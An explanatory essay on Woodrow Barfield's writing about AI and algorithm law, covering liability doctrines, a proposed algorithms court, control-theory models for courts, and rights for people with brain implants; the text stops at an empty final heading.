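# Woodrow Barfield on whether artificial intelligence needs its own law

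## Who is Woodrow Barfield, and what does he mean by a law of artificial intelligence?

Woodrow Barfield is an engineer with two law degrees who writes about how courts and legislators should treat artificial intelligence (AI), algorithms, robots and computing devices implanted in the human body. He was a professor of industrial and systems engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle. Most of his legal work since 2015 is in books, several of them large collections that he edited or co-edited. In these books he describes a branch of law that is still forming, which he calls a law of artificial intelligence or, when it deals with algorithms, a law of algorithms.

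Barfield worked in engineering before he studied law. In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield (2015) recalls that as a graduate student at Purdue University in the mid-1980s, he worked on making computers easier to use. He shared an office with robotics and manufacturing students who were trying to remove the human from the system altogether. As a professor, he worked on virtual reality, augmented reality (which lays computer images over a view of the real world) and wearable computers. *The rise of the cyborgs* (2016), a notice from his publisher Springer, adds that he headed his university's Sensory Engineering Laboratory. He then went to law school because he was interested in intellectual property and in whether an AI could hold human rights. He studied for a JD, the basic American law degree, and an LLM, a master's degree in law.

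*Cyber-Humans*, a book for the general public and academics, argues that people with implants will merge with increasingly intelligent machines. Barfield edited the 25-chapter *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with Ugo Pagallo, professor of jurisprudence and legal informatics at the University of Turin. Two books followed in 2020. Barfield alone edited *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, which has 35 chapters by American, European and Asian authors and is dated 2021 in print. He and Pagallo wrote *Advanced Introduction to Law and Artificial Intelligence*, a short textbook for students of law and the social sciences. Lifeboat's online biography, *Professor Woodrow (Woody) Barfield*, also lists *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, a 2024 collection that he co-edited. The latest of the main texts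 is the second edition of Barfield and Pagallo's *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Other scholars wrote most of the chapters in the edited volumes, so Barfield's own views have to come from his prefaces, his opening chapters and the books and papers he wrote himself.

### A field gathered from older fields

Barfield's short essay for his publisher's blog, *Algorithms Reaching into Society, our Bodies and our Brain* (2020), describes a series of problems that lawyers would normally send to different specialists. A program that learns on its own can compose music or devise an invention, but copyright and patent law don't allow a non-human entity to be the owner. A program trained on biased data makes biased decisions about people, which is a matter of constitutional and human rights. Pacemakers and cochlear implants depend on algorithms inside the body, and future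 implants might let someone edit a patient's memories or send an advertisement straight to the brain. Barfield concludes that all of these problems call for a law of algorithms. He defines the field by the technology they share, although they have no legal rule in common.

Woodrow and Jessica Barfield give a fuller account in *An Introduction to Law and Algorithms*, the first chapter of the Cambridge handbook. They define an algorithm as a set of rules or instructions for performing calculations or, more generally, a problem-solving procedure that produces a certain output. They give two reasons why algorithms need their own law. The first is that algorithms are a fundamental building block of biological and non-biological systems. This reason is weak, since arithmetic is a building block of just as many systems and nobody speaks of a law of arithmetic. Their second and stronger reason is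 that people are already litigating over algorithms in patent, free speech, civil rights, employment and criminal law.

Barfield and Barfield give the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008, as an example of the law of artificial intelligence. The statute does not mention algorithms, but they include it because software collects and analyses the data. It restricts the collection and storage of data such as face scans and thumbprints, and it lets private individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Facebook users in Illinois sued under it because the company had scanned their photographs to suggest whom to tag. In another case, a visitor's family sued the amusement park company Six Flags over a thumbprint taken without informed consent, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a claimant need not prove any injury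 beyond the violation itself.

The Barfields interpret patent law even more broadly. In 2013 the US Supreme Court decided whether Myriad Genetics could patent human genes that it had located and isolated. The Court treated the case as one about products of nature, but the Barfields treat it as one about algorithms, reasoning that DNA is a set of instructions for making proteins. A field defined this broadly can include almost any dispute, and telling a judge that a gene patent belongs to the same body of law as a face scan does little to help the judge rule on it.

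Barfield and Barfield's narrower claim, that the law of algorithms is still in its early stages, is easier to accept. They expect it to grow largely as American judge-made law usually does, with each decided case becoming a precedent for the next. There was little legislation when they wrote. To show that lawmakers in the United States, Europe and Asia were starting to discuss regulation, they cite a robot ethics charter that the South Korean government proposed in 2007, five principles from a British research council and seven from an association of computing professionals, none of which is a binding statute.

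The arrangement of the books is consistent with this view of the field as assembled from existing parts. The *Advanced Introduction* has a chapter each on human rights, constitutional law, legal personality, data protection, tort (the law of civil wrongs), criminal law, copyright, patents and business law. The chapter titled "Looking Ahead: Towards a Law of Artificial Intelligence" comes only at the end.

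### Why AI is hard to define

That title repeats, almost word for word, the name of Barfield's opening chapter in the 2018 handbook, "Towards a law of artificial intelligence". The word "towards" describes his aim fairly, since it presents the law of AI as something still to be reached. Later scholars cite the 38-page chapter for a point made roughly halfway through, that AI has no standard accepted definition. Lim and Morgan (2024) cite it for this in *Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*.

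A statute on AI has to state what it covers, and the barrister Jacob Turner calls a definition the prerequisite for any theory of regulation. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) collects definitions from computer science, philosophy, law and public policy. Several define AI as whatever performs tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them. A pocket calculator meets that test unless one decides that arithmetic no longer needs intelligence, in which case the definition changes each time machines become able to do a new task. Another definition treats intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. It avoids the comparison with people, but a legislator who adopted it would have to explain why a thermostat, which achieves the goal of keeping a room warm, is not AI.

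Specialists also disagree about whether AI must work in a particular way. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) reports that some researchers accept anything that mimics human intelligence, however it works, while others accept only programs that mimic the way humans think. Some people in information systems would call much of what is labelled AI merely complex software. Turner tries to avoid the dispute with a definition for lawyers, which depends on whether a system can make decisions based on principles.

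Barfield's move from "artificial intelligence" in 2018 to "algorithms" in 2020 eases the difficulty in one respect, because a court can identify a set of instructions without first deciding what intelligence is. But "algorithms" is also a broader term. As the Myriad example shows, the instructions in a living cell are algorithms too under the Barfields' definition, so the law of algorithms covers a great deal that nobody would call AI.

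### The field in 2018 and in 2025

The two editions of the *Research Handbook* were published six and a half years apart. Barfield and Pagallo edited both. The chapters don't necessarily reflect Barfield's own views, but the topics they cover are the best available evidence of what the two editors considered part of the field.

| | 2018 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 25 chapters in five parts | 31 chapters in four parts |
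| Fundamental rights and constitutional law | A part of its own, with five chapters | No separate part |
| Intellectual property | A part of its own, with five chapters | Three chapters, in a part shared with business law |
| Crimes, contracts and torts | Spread over several parts | A part of its own |
| Barfield's own chapter | "Towards a law of artificial intelligence" | "A computational thinking approach for law and artificial intelligence" |

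The largest change is that legislation now targets AI by name. The longest chapter in the second edition of the *Research Handbook*, at 52 pages, is Nathalie Nevejans's overview of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that imposes duties on makers and users of AI systems according to the risk involved. Work that follows legislation this closely goes out of date quickly. Ronald Loui's chapter, for example, discusses what to add to the EU's AI Liability Directive, which never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025, four months before the book appeared, that it would withdraw the proposal.

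Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, is also a new topic. Jakob Mökander, Justin Curl and Mihir Kshirsagar contribute a blueprint for auditing it, and the index of the *Research Handbook* shows that they cover practical matters such as how much access an auditor gets. Other new chapters cover consumer law, the taxation of AI, and AI as evidence in court.

The shift is easier to see in the work of authors who appear in both editions. Fumio Shimpo wrote in 2018 about Japan's strategy "toward establishing basic principles" and in 2025 about Japan's regulation, management and governance of AI. Liza Vertinsky went from "Thinking machines and patent law" to patent policy for responsible AI design. Some of the more speculative topics have also disappeared from the chapter titles. The first edition of the *Research handbook* had chapters on legal personhood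 for intelligent robots and on a right to privacy for AI. The second has neither, and Shawn Bayern's chapter in it is titled "False agency in artificial intelligence". Titles are limited evidence, but the field's attention seems to have moved from what an AI might be entitled to toward what its makers and users must do.

### The doctrines at issue

A *legal doctrine* is a settled set of rules that courts apply to a type of dispute. Under the doctrine of battery, for example, someone who deliberately strikes another person without consent owes compensation. A court can apply that rule without a new statute, whether the person used a fist, a stick or a drone.

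*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages is negligent, but a careful driver whose sound tyre bursts without warning usually is not. Foreseeability is harder to apply to AI, because a system that learns from data may do things its makers did not anticipate. In the foreword to Barfield's Cambridge handbook, Lord Hodge, a justice of the United Kingdom Supreme Court, argues that new rules will be needed to assign liability where no human foresaw the damage.

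*Strict product liability* is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless. If a kettle's handle snaps because of a flaw in the casting and scalds the buyer, the manufacturer pays even if the factory took every precaution. The buyer still has to prove the defect. Hodge doubts that this doctrine suits most cases of harm by what he calls a thinking algorithm, because such an algorithm may cause damage through its own analysis of data without being defective.

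Before a court can apply strict product liability to software, it has to decide whether software is a product. According to Barfield and Barfield, software classed as a product is subject to strict product liability, while software classed as a service is subject to liability for professional misconduct. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* sets out a similar choice, but with negligence applying to services. The Barfields are too quick to tie the classification to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, because the code governs contracts. A court can treat a program as goods in a sale without deciding that an injured stranger can sue its maker in tort.

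A *legal person* is a human or an entity, such as a company, that the law allows to hold rights and duties and to be sued. A company can own a warehouse and pay damages when its roof falls in, but an AI system can do neither. In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield illustrates the difference with Steve Mann, a professor who wears computing equipment on his body and was assaulted for it in a Paris restaurant in 2012. Mann could sue on his own behalf, but an intelligent machine attacked there could not.

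The lack of legal personality matters just as much when an AI system causes harm. Barfield and Barfield reason that if a programmer wrote the instructions, a court can trace the harm to that person and treat the code as evidence of what they intended. If the algorithm came from deep learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from large amounts of data, there may be no such author, and possibly no legal person to hold liable. Phillip Morgan, in a chapter that Lim and Morgan summarise, finds a similar gap in the workplace. An employer is ordinarily liable for the wrongs of its employees, but an AI system that replaces an employee cannot commit a tort, so there is no wrong for which the employer can be liable. An injured person might still sue the employer or the manufacturer for negligence, or claim that the product was defective, but each route has the difficulties described above.

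## Does Barfield think AI needs new legal doctrines?

Barfield mostly doesn't think AI needs new doctrines. He expects courts to apply existing ones, such as negligence and strict product liability, in most disputes, but he wants them to look much more closely at how the technology works. He sees gaps in the law where no human wrote the code that caused the harm, or where no human composed the music or made the invention in dispute. His boldest proposal for ordinary AI disputes is a new court rather than a new rule of liability, although he also calls for a law of the cyborg for people with computing devices in their bodies.

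### Reading the code

The patent examples in Barfield and Barfield's chapter of the Cambridge handbook show how existing doctrine can be applied to software. The US Supreme Court has long refused patents on laws of nature and mathematical formulas. In a dispute over an antenna whose wires followed a formula, the Court said that an inventor may patent a new and useful structure built with the help of a formula, but not the formula itself. The Barfields conclude that a judge should treat the formula in a patent claim as already known and ask whether the process as a whole is new and useful. That test works for software without any change. On liability for software, they likewise ask courts to choose between the existing categories of product and service rather than create a third.

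The Barfields want to change how courts examine evidence. They think a judge can work out a program's purpose from its code, much as judges work out a statute's purpose from its wording. Their example is a nine-line program that finds the largest number in a list. It sets the first number aside, runs itself on the rest of the list to find the largest number there, and compares the two. When only one number is left, it returns that number and stops. An expert could explain this program to a jury in a few minutes.

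Few programs that injure people are so simple. The Barfields' own next example is a robot that damages property by using too much force. The relevant code includes models of force, vision and movement, full of matrix calculations that a judge without engineering training would struggle to follow. They add that many algorithms usually contribute to an outcome, so there may be no single line responsible. They also ask where in the code of biased sentencing software the bias appears. For a system that learned from data, there is often no such line, because the bias comes from the training data and is spread across the numbers the system derived from it.

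No programmer wrote the code of a learned algorithm, so the Barfields also ask whether a court should examine that code for the "intent" of the non-human system that produced it. They answer, attributing the point to others, that this makes sense only if the law treats the system as a legal person. They call the present position a grey area and do not say that legislators should grant that status. They are similarly cautious about authorship. They ask which part of an algorithm independently creates a painting or a piece of music, but that question doesn't settle who, if anyone, owns the copyright.

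The liability gap is narrower than this suggests. A company that trains and sells an AI system is already a legal person, and a claimant can sue it over poor testing or missing warnings without showing that the system intended anything, because neither negligence nor strict product liability requires intent. The gap is more serious in criminal law and in the torts that protect business interests, where a court often has to find that someone meant to cause harm.

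### A court for algorithms

The Barfields propose a specialised court for disputes over algorithms and other AI techniques, because complex code is hard to explain to a judge or jury. They compare the idea with Ryan Calo's proposal for a federal agency to regulate robotics. They also point out that the United States already has separate courts for tax, bankruptcy and foreign intelligence surveillance.

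Those courts are not a very close comparison. A tax court applies one body of law, whereas a court for algorithms would hear cases about car crashes, biased criminal sentences and copyright, which share only the technology. Its judges would need to know tort, criminal and copyright law as well as programming. As software spreads, it would also become harder to decide which disputes belong in the ordinary courts.

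The proposal does address a real problem, however. In the foreword to Barfield's handbook, Lord Hodge expects judges to need more help from expert witnesses and warns that the cost and complexity of such litigation may keep people from obtaining justice. Judges who could read code would need less instruction, but the parties would still have to pay someone to examine the system and explain what it did.

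### Control theory as a guide for courts

In a 2021 paper, Barfield describes in more detail what a court should look for. He takes his concepts from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with making a system reach and keep a desired state. He objects that lawyers tend to look only at what an AI system did and treat the system itself as a *black box*, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings are hidden or hard to understand.

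In Barfield's model, data enters the system as *input*, along with a reference value that represents the desired result. An *algorithm* processes the input and produces an *output*, such as the movement of a robot's arm. A *sensor* measures the output, and the difference between the measurement and the reference value is the *error signal*. A *controller* uses the error signal to adjust the system, and the cycle repeats. Barfield calls this a *closed-loop system* because it uses measurements of its own output to correct itself. An *open-loop system* has no such feedback. A toaster set for two minutes is open-loop, because it heats for that long regardless of how brown the bread is.

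Barfield does not always use these terms consistently. In the handbook chapter, he and Jessica Barfield say that the number-finding program is not open-loop because it is guaranteed to stop. Under the definition in his control theory paper, whether a program stops does not determine whether it is open-loop, and a program that never measures its result against a target has no feedback.

The simplest controller that he describes with a formula uses *proportional control*, in which the size of the correction depends on the size of the error:

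c(t) = Kc·e(t) + cs

c(t) is the controller's output at time t, and e(t) is the error. Kc is the *gain*, which sets how strongly the controller reacts, and cs is the output that keeps the system steady when there is no error.

For example, a car's cruise control might be set to 100 km/h (the numbers are not Barfield's). The car needs 20% throttle to hold that speed on a flat road, so cs is 20, and about 30% on a hill. The error is the set speed minus the actual speed. If Kc is 2, the controller adds 2% throttle for each km/h of error. On the hill, the car slows until the error is 5 km/h, because 20 + 2 × 5 = 30, and it settles at 95 km/h. If Kc is 10, an error of 1 km/h is enough, and the car settles at 99 km/h.

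A higher gain therefore gives a more accurate speed, but it can also make the controller overreact. If a gust of wind slows the car by 3 km/h on a flat road, a controller with a gain of 2 raises the throttle to 26%, while a gain of 10 raises it to 50%. If the engine responds late, the car may overshoot and the controller may then cut the throttle too far. Barfield warns that too much gain can make a system start to oscillate in this way and that something in it may break.

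He connects each part of the loop to a legal question. Applied to the same car, the connections look roughly like this:

| Fact about the car | Legal question |
|---|---|
| The speed sensor was faulty when the car left the factory | Manufacturing defect, under strict product liability |
| The designers set the gain so high that every car of the model surges on hills | Design defect, and whether the designers took reasonable care |
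| The designers ignored steep hills that they should have expected | Foreseeability, under negligence |
| The system worked properly, but the driver pressed the wrong pedal | Operator error |

The most useful connection is with foreseeability. Feedback corrects an error after it occurs, while *feedforward* control acts in advance, as when a cruise control uses satellite positioning to detect a slope and adjusts the throttle before the car changes speed. Feedforward control works only if the designers have predicted what might disturb the system and what the effect would be. When an unexpected disturbance causes an accident, the engineering question of whether the design allowed for it leads directly to the legal question of whether the designers should have foreseen it. Barfield gives the early example of an American factory worker killed by an industrial robot in 1979. The family sued the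 manufacturers for negligent design and failure to warn of foreseeable dangers, and a jury awarded a large sum.

His classification is less reliable elsewhere. He says that if harm results from a lack of feedback, the claim is for negligent design, not strict product liability. But leaving out a feedback loop is a design choice, and he explains earlier in the paper that strict product liability covers dangerous designs.

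A more basic difficulty is that an error signal measures how far a system departs from what its designer wanted, but a court often has to decide whether the designer should have wanted it. When Facebook scanned its users' photographs in Illinois, the software did what the company intended, so an engineer would have found no error to correct. The users still had grounds to sue under the state's biometric privacy statute.

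### Michigan's fraud system

Barfield applies the model to government agencies as well as machines. His main example is MiDAS, a computer system that searched the database of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency. With no human involved, it wrongly determined that someone had defrauded the unemployment system and owed restitution, penalties and interest. It then intercepted that person's tax refunds for two years.

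Barfield draws MiDAS as an open-loop system but says he does not know whether it had feedback. Feedback may matter less than he supposes. It helps a cruise control because the sensor measures the car's actual speed, but MiDAS could have repeated its mistake if it had checked its accusations against the same database. It needed outside information, such as a reply from the accused person or a review by an official. The constitutional right to due process, which generally includes notice and a chance to respond, is a better guide to what went wrong than whether the loop was open or closed.

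A court may also be unable to look inside a system. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a convicted defendant objected to risk-assessment software used at his sentencing because its workings were a trade secret and he could not challenge its accuracy. Barfield suggests that this secrecy may have violated the defendant's right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had rejected that argument in 2016. Knowledge of control theory would not have helped the defendant without a rule giving him access to the software.

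### The runaway van

The case Barfield examines most closely concerns Kathleen Jarvis's Ford Aerostar van. She said the six-day-old van accelerated without her touching the accelerator and did not stop when she pumped the brakes. Her electrical expert, Samuel Sero, argued that two simultaneous wiring faults could have sent current to the cruise control and opened the throttle. Ford's expert agreed that a short in two particular wires would open the throttle. The experts disagreed about whether such faults could occur spontaneously and whether the dump valve, a safety device, would have disengaged the cruise control as soon as Jarvis braked.

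Barfield presents this testimony as control theory in use. He says the court needed to understand how the system worked and how its feedback loops controlled it, whether or not anyone could identify a specific defect. He does not discuss how the case ended, and the ending weakens his claim.

The jury found that Ford had been negligent in designing the cruise control but had not designed it "in a defective manner", which defeated the strict liability claim. It assigned 65% of the fault to Ford and 35% to Jarvis. The trial judge overrode the verdict and entered judgment for Ford, partly because Sero had not shown that the faults were likely to occur. On appeal, in *Jarvis v. Ford Motor Company* (2002), the Second Circuit vacated that judgment and ordered the judge to reinstate the verdict, minus payments Jarvis had received from other sources. The verdict looks inconsistent, since it is hard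 to see how a design can be negligent but not defective. The court held that Ford had raised this objection too late, so the case is weak authority for treating negligence and defectiveness as separate questions.

The court held that Jarvis did not have to prove which defect caused the van to accelerate, and this is the point that matters for Barfield. Under New York law, a jury may infer a defect from proof that a product did not perform as its manufacturer intended. The jury had testimony from Jarvis and from five other people who described similar incidents in Aerostars, along with evidence that Ford had received reports of sudden acceleration in 560 of the vans. Sero's theory helped explain how the acceleration could have happened, but the jury did not need to accept it as the proven cause.

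Barfield mentions this route earlier in the paper, citing Pagallo on malfunction liability, under which a claimant can prove a defect by circumstantial evidence. He suggests using it when an AI system is too badly damaged to examine. But in *Jarvis* the jury could infer a defect even though the van survived and Ford's expert inspected the ground wire and tested the dump valve.

Technical evidence still matters in some cases. The Second Circuit said that if Jarvis had been found unconscious, with no memory of the accident and no witnesses, she would have had to rely more on scientific proof. Technical evidence can also help show that a remedy was available. Sero testified that a switch costing a few dollars at most could have cut power to the cruise control when it was not in use. The court weighed that cost against the risk of a catastrophic accident when considering whether Ford had taken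 reasonable care. A claimant therefore benefits from knowing how a system works but doesn't always have to explain exactly how it failed.

### Where the engineering stops helping

A 1991 cruise control is also a poor model for much of today's AI. An engineer can state the function of each of its wires and valves, so an expert can ask which part failed. A neural network computes its answers with a very large number of numerical weights, which are set during training rather than chosen one by one by an engineer. In training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This is a feedback loop, but a diagram of it would explain how the network got its weights, not why it mistook a cyclist for a shadow.

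Barfield suggests that a system's *transfer function*, the mathematical relationship between its input and output, could make its decisions more transparent. This may be a short equation for a simple controller, but the equivalent for a large neural network is the whole network with all its weights, which the court already could not understand. Control theory is more useful for the equipment around a learned model, such as sensors, brakes and limits on force, than for the model itself.

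Barfield acknowledges some of these limits. Most of his examples have a single feedback loop, while most AI systems have many, and a system with no identifiable control structure is harder to describe in his terms. He says scholars still need to match the engineering concepts to the elements of each legal claim.

He also says little about moral decisions. He briefly proposes that a system facing a moral dilemma could alert a human or, if there is no time, choose the least harmful option from a ranking programmed in advance. He wants public policy to determine the ranking. This would require new rules, because existing negligence law does not provide a ranked list of harms that an engineer could program.

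Four years later, in *A computational thinking approach for law and artificial intelligence*, Barfield (2025) argued more broadly that legal scholars and legislators need to understand basic computing concepts to regulate AI effectively and write statutes that stay relevant as it develops. Much of the chapter is about the growth of computing power, and he discusses negligence and product liability only briefly. His advice could help legislators avoid statutes that depend on what machines can do this year, but it does not address who should pay when a machine causes harm, which a new doctrine would have to settle.

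### Can the courts adapt in time?

Other lawyers also rely on existing doctrine, some with more confidence than Barfield. Participants in the European debate at one stage considered an "electronic personality" for robots and an entirely new legal framework for AI. De Elizalde (2022), in *Martin Ebers and Susana Navas (eds) Algorithms and Law*, observed that by then they increasingly assumed the law could deal with AI, though with changes.

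In the United States, Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputed the emerging consensus that robots will seriously challenge negligence and design defect law. His title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without it. *Jarvis* rests on a similar inference. The court relied on a 1973 New York case about a car that had drifted into oncoming traffic, in which the judges held that the claimant need not prove the specific defect, "especially where the product is complicated in nature". That rule, first applied to a steering fault, helped a claimant with an electronic cruise control almost thirty years later, and it could help someone injured by a robot whose code nobody can explain.

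The inference depends on knowing what the product should have done, which is easy for a van that accelerates by itself and harder for a system that gives medical advice or trades shares. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, a 2020 law review article, takes a middle position and proposes rules to supplement existing liability law. The rules would be quasi-safe harbours, standards that give some protection to those who meet them. Manufacturers would then know in advance what they have to do, instead of finding out from a jury after someone has been hurt.

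Hodge goes further than Barfield on both the rules and who should make them. He doubts that product liability is a suitable model and suggests that legislatures consider no-fault compensation, compulsory insurance or legal personality for programs with specific purposes, though he doesn't commit to any of these. He warns that strict liability might set too high a standard and that insurers might refuse to cover the losses an algorithm could cause in financial services. He also thinks contract law may need more radical change if programs begin to adjust contractual rights and obligations among themselves without human input.

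He disagrees most sharply with the Barfields about timing. They expect much of the law of algorithms to emerge as courts decide cases, while he is not persuaded that piecemeal innovation by courts can achieve what is needed "in a realistic timescale". *Jarvis* supports his view. The accident happened in July 1991 and the appeal court ruled in February 2002, when the van's design was more than ten years old. A specialised court might have understood the wiring sooner, but it could not have ruled on the design until someone had been injured and had sued.

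## How do rapid change and the merging of humans and machines shape his view of the law?

Barfield expects computing technology to improve at an accelerating rate and to move into the human body, so he asks for more new law than he does in disputes over ordinary software. He relies mostly on existing doctrine when a van accelerates by itself, but he thinks that doctrine is inadequate when an outsider can access a computer inside someone's brain.

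### Exponential technology and steady institutions

In an interview with Yueh-Hsuan Weng in March 2016, Barfield called himself "somewhat of a Kurzweilian", after Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author at Google. Kurzweil's *law of accelerating returns* holds that technological change is exponential, because each generation of technology helps people build the next. If a capability starts at Q0 and doubles every T years, its level after t years is:

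Q(t) = Q0 · 2^(t/T)

Computing power that doubles every two years is 32 times greater after ten years and about 1,000 times greater after twenty. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same amount to be added every two years would predict only 11 times as much after twenty. In another 2016 interview, with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Barfield said that society largely plans as if technology improved by a fixed amount like this. He expected that schools, businesses and the law would all have to adapt faster.

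The law of accelerating returns extrapolates a trend and is not a law of nature. It also fits some technologies better than others, since surgery and clinical trials do not get faster just because computer chips do. In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield described an artificial hippocampus, a memory implant that Theodore Berger's team was designing and testing. Seven years later, in "Cyborgs and Law", his paper in Michałowska's collection *Crossing the Border of Humanity* (2022), he still called it a prototype.

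Barfield has barely changed his estimate of when machines could become more intelligent than people. In *Cyber-Humans*, he wrote that this could happen before mid-century, and in 2016 he expected it at some point this century. His 2024 blog post *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, which introduces the collection of that name, again gives mid-century as a possibility. By late 2026, some forecasters expected it much sooner.

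In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield wrote that being off by a century or two is insignificant compared with the age of the Earth. Even a decade matters a great deal to a legislator. The dispute over Kathleen Jarvis's van took more than a decade to get from accident to appeal.

### Why he expects a merger

In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield argues that people's mental abilities have stayed roughly the same for thousands of years, while machines are quickly improving in intelligence, senses and movement. If both trends continue, machines will overtake people. But people are taking computing devices into their bodies, and engineers are giving robots human faces and expressions. Barfield concludes that people and machines will merge, probably this century or early in the next, and that people who do not merge risk becoming inconsequential or even extinct.

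The two trends alone don't support the conclusion, because people can use a powerful machine without implanting it, as they do with a phone. Barfield answers that machines far more intelligent than people will not remain tools. Even then, an implant might not help much, since a person who relies on an AI for part of their thinking may be more exposed to it than someone who can stop using it.

He is also inconsistent about how much choice people have. In the first chapter he calls the merger inevitable and says it will not be a conscious decision, but in the preface he stresses the importance of society's decisions about enhancement. The second position gives the law a larger role, but even if the merger is inevitable, legislators could still decide who may alter an implant and who pays when it fails.

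His later work develops each half of the argument. The 2020 essay describes algorithms as "migrating" from outside the body to inside it. The abstract of his later chapter *Cyber-Humans and Robotics* describes people becoming more machine-like in how they compute and robots becoming more human-like.

The 2024 handbook, which he edited with Weng and Pagallo, concentrates on robots. In his blog post about it, Barfield says people react to humanoid robots as if the robots had minds, and may even discriminate against them. He therefore wants lawyers to study the interaction between person and robot as well as the machine. The collection includes work on emotional attachment to robots in family law, robots in religious settings and the taxation of robots at work. These topics are more immediate than a merger of humans and machines, because people can become attached to robots much less intelligent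 than they are.

### Who counts as a cyborg

People commonly define a *cyborg* as a person whose body or mind depends on, or gets help from, a mechanical or electronic device. Barfield adds that the device must be able to compute and use closed-loop feedback. In *Law, Cyborgs, and Technologically Enhanced Brains*, Barfield and Williams (2017) therefore leave aside the carbon-fibre legs that some runners use, because they do not compute.

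The definition may exclude the cochlear implant, one of Barfield's favourite examples. He and Alexander Williams describe a device in which a microphone picks up sound, a processor converts it into electrical signals, and electrodes pass these to the auditory nerve. No part of the device as described measures the result and corrects it, so it is open-loop.

The number of cyborgs also depends heavily on the definition. *Cyber-Humans* cites an estimate that about 25 million Americans have some artificial part, but puts the number whose brain function has been artificially enhanced or replaced only in the thousands. A speaker at a Brookings (2016) event used the word more loosely, saying that people who carry phones everywhere are already technologically enhanced and that society was taking its first steps toward "a law of cyborgs".

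Barfield told the IEET that someone becomes more cyborg than human when technology performs a significant amount of the brain's information processing. Replacing a liver or kidney doesn't count. One way to express the share is:

s = M / (M + B)

One formula for the machine share of a person, which is not Barfield's, is M / (M + B), where M is the number of operations per second that the implant performs and B is the number the brain performs. Suppose the brain performs one quadrillion operations per second, roughly the scale Barfield suggests, and an implant that sharpens night vision performs two quadrillion. By this measure the person is two-thirds machine, although their memories and character are unchanged. A device that treats Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain may compute very little but affect the person much more. A court would learn more by asking how a device affects someone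 than by counting its calculations.

### Memories and advertisements

Existing law covers many problems with implants. Barfield and Williams point to product liability for a defective device and medical malpractice for a careless operation. The law can also deal fairly easily with physical attacks. *Cyber-Humans* notes that touching someone's cane can be battery, because courts treat the cane as an extension of the body. The book applies the same reasoning to Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist whose head-mounted antenna turns colours into sounds. British authorities eventually accepted a passport photograph that showed the antenna.

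Editing someone's memory from a distance is harder to classify. An intruder might use a wireless connection to add a false memory. Barfield and Williams suggest claims for trespass, or for assault and battery, but a court would have to decide whether a radio signal counts as physical contact. They also ask what should happen if the intruder influences the person to commit a crime. A software expert might then have to establish whether the guilty intention came from the defendant or someone else.

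The government might also want to alter an implant. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), officials wanted to force antipsychotic drugs on a man charged with fraud so that he could stand trial. The Supreme Court set aside the order to medicate him because the lower court had not made the necessary findings, but it did not rule out such treatment in other cases. Barfield and Williams fear that similar reasoning could let the government edit a defendant's implant, which they would regard as a violation of human rights.

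The need for new law is clearest in advertising. Barfield and Williams argue that if the US Constitution stops the government from putting words in a person's mouth, it must also stop it from putting thoughts in their head. But the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not a company that sends advertisements to an implant. A claim for battery might also fail if the user had accepted the company's terms. They discuss a proposal by Jan Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel of the University of Hamburg that would make it a crime, for companies as well as officials, to interfere with another person's mental integrity by undermining their mental control.

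Searches are an easier case. US police generally need a warrant to open a closed container or search a phone, and Barfield and Williams think courts should give a memory implant at least the same protection. They expect the comparison with a container to fail once implants connect to networks and to one another.

### Ownership and disability

Barfield asks who would own a work created by an enhanced mind: the person, the manufacturer of the implant or the designer of its software. Barfield and Williams also suggest that copyright in an implant's software could lead to legally protected thoughts. They rely on American court decisions holding that copyright covers programs stored on chips and that loading a program into memory makes a copy.

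Those decisions protect the program, however, but not what someone produces with it. A company that sells word-processing software does not own its customers' novels. The person with the implant would normally have the best claim to what they produce with it, unless the software did so much of the work that no human was really the author. Their question about whether a patient must accept a licence to get software updates is more practical, because a manufacturer could use the licence terms to control a device that the patient cannot easily remove.

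Disability law raises a different problem. Barfield points out that someone whose artificial arm is stronger than a natural one may outperform colleagues and still count as disabled. In *Cyber-Humans* he asks whether such a person truly meets the British definition of disability, which requires a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal activities.

The law already addresses whether someone with a prosthesis counts as disabled, though Barfield may not like its answer. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, courts generally ignore the benefit of a prosthesis when they decide whether someone is disabled, and a 2008 amendment to the Americans with Disabilities Act has much the same effect. Without this rule, an employer could dismiss someone for wearing an artificial leg and then argue that the person wasn't disabled because the leg worked so well. The rule may be too generous to a worker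 with a superhuman arm, but that is a reason to adjust the definition of disability rather than create a separate body of law.

### The law of the cyborg

Barfield and Williams conclude that existing law applies to cyborg technology, often indirectly, but is insufficient. They call for a "law of the cyborg" because the technology creates "a new way of being and sense of self". This is the strongest demand for new law in Barfield's work. Their examples support a narrower demand, because existing rules fit product defects, careless surgery and police searches fairly well, but not private interference with thought.

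The 2022 paper is more specific about the new law's content. It proposes a right against the use of cyborg technology by coercion or without consent, a right to mental privacy, and a right to psychological continuity, which would protect a person's identity from changes by others. Even these rights have older roots. Barfield traces psychological continuity to the right to identity, which the European Court of Human Rights developed from the right to private life. He also expects criminal, tort, property and consumer law to keep protecting cyborgs alongside the new rights.

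### What he wanted governments to do

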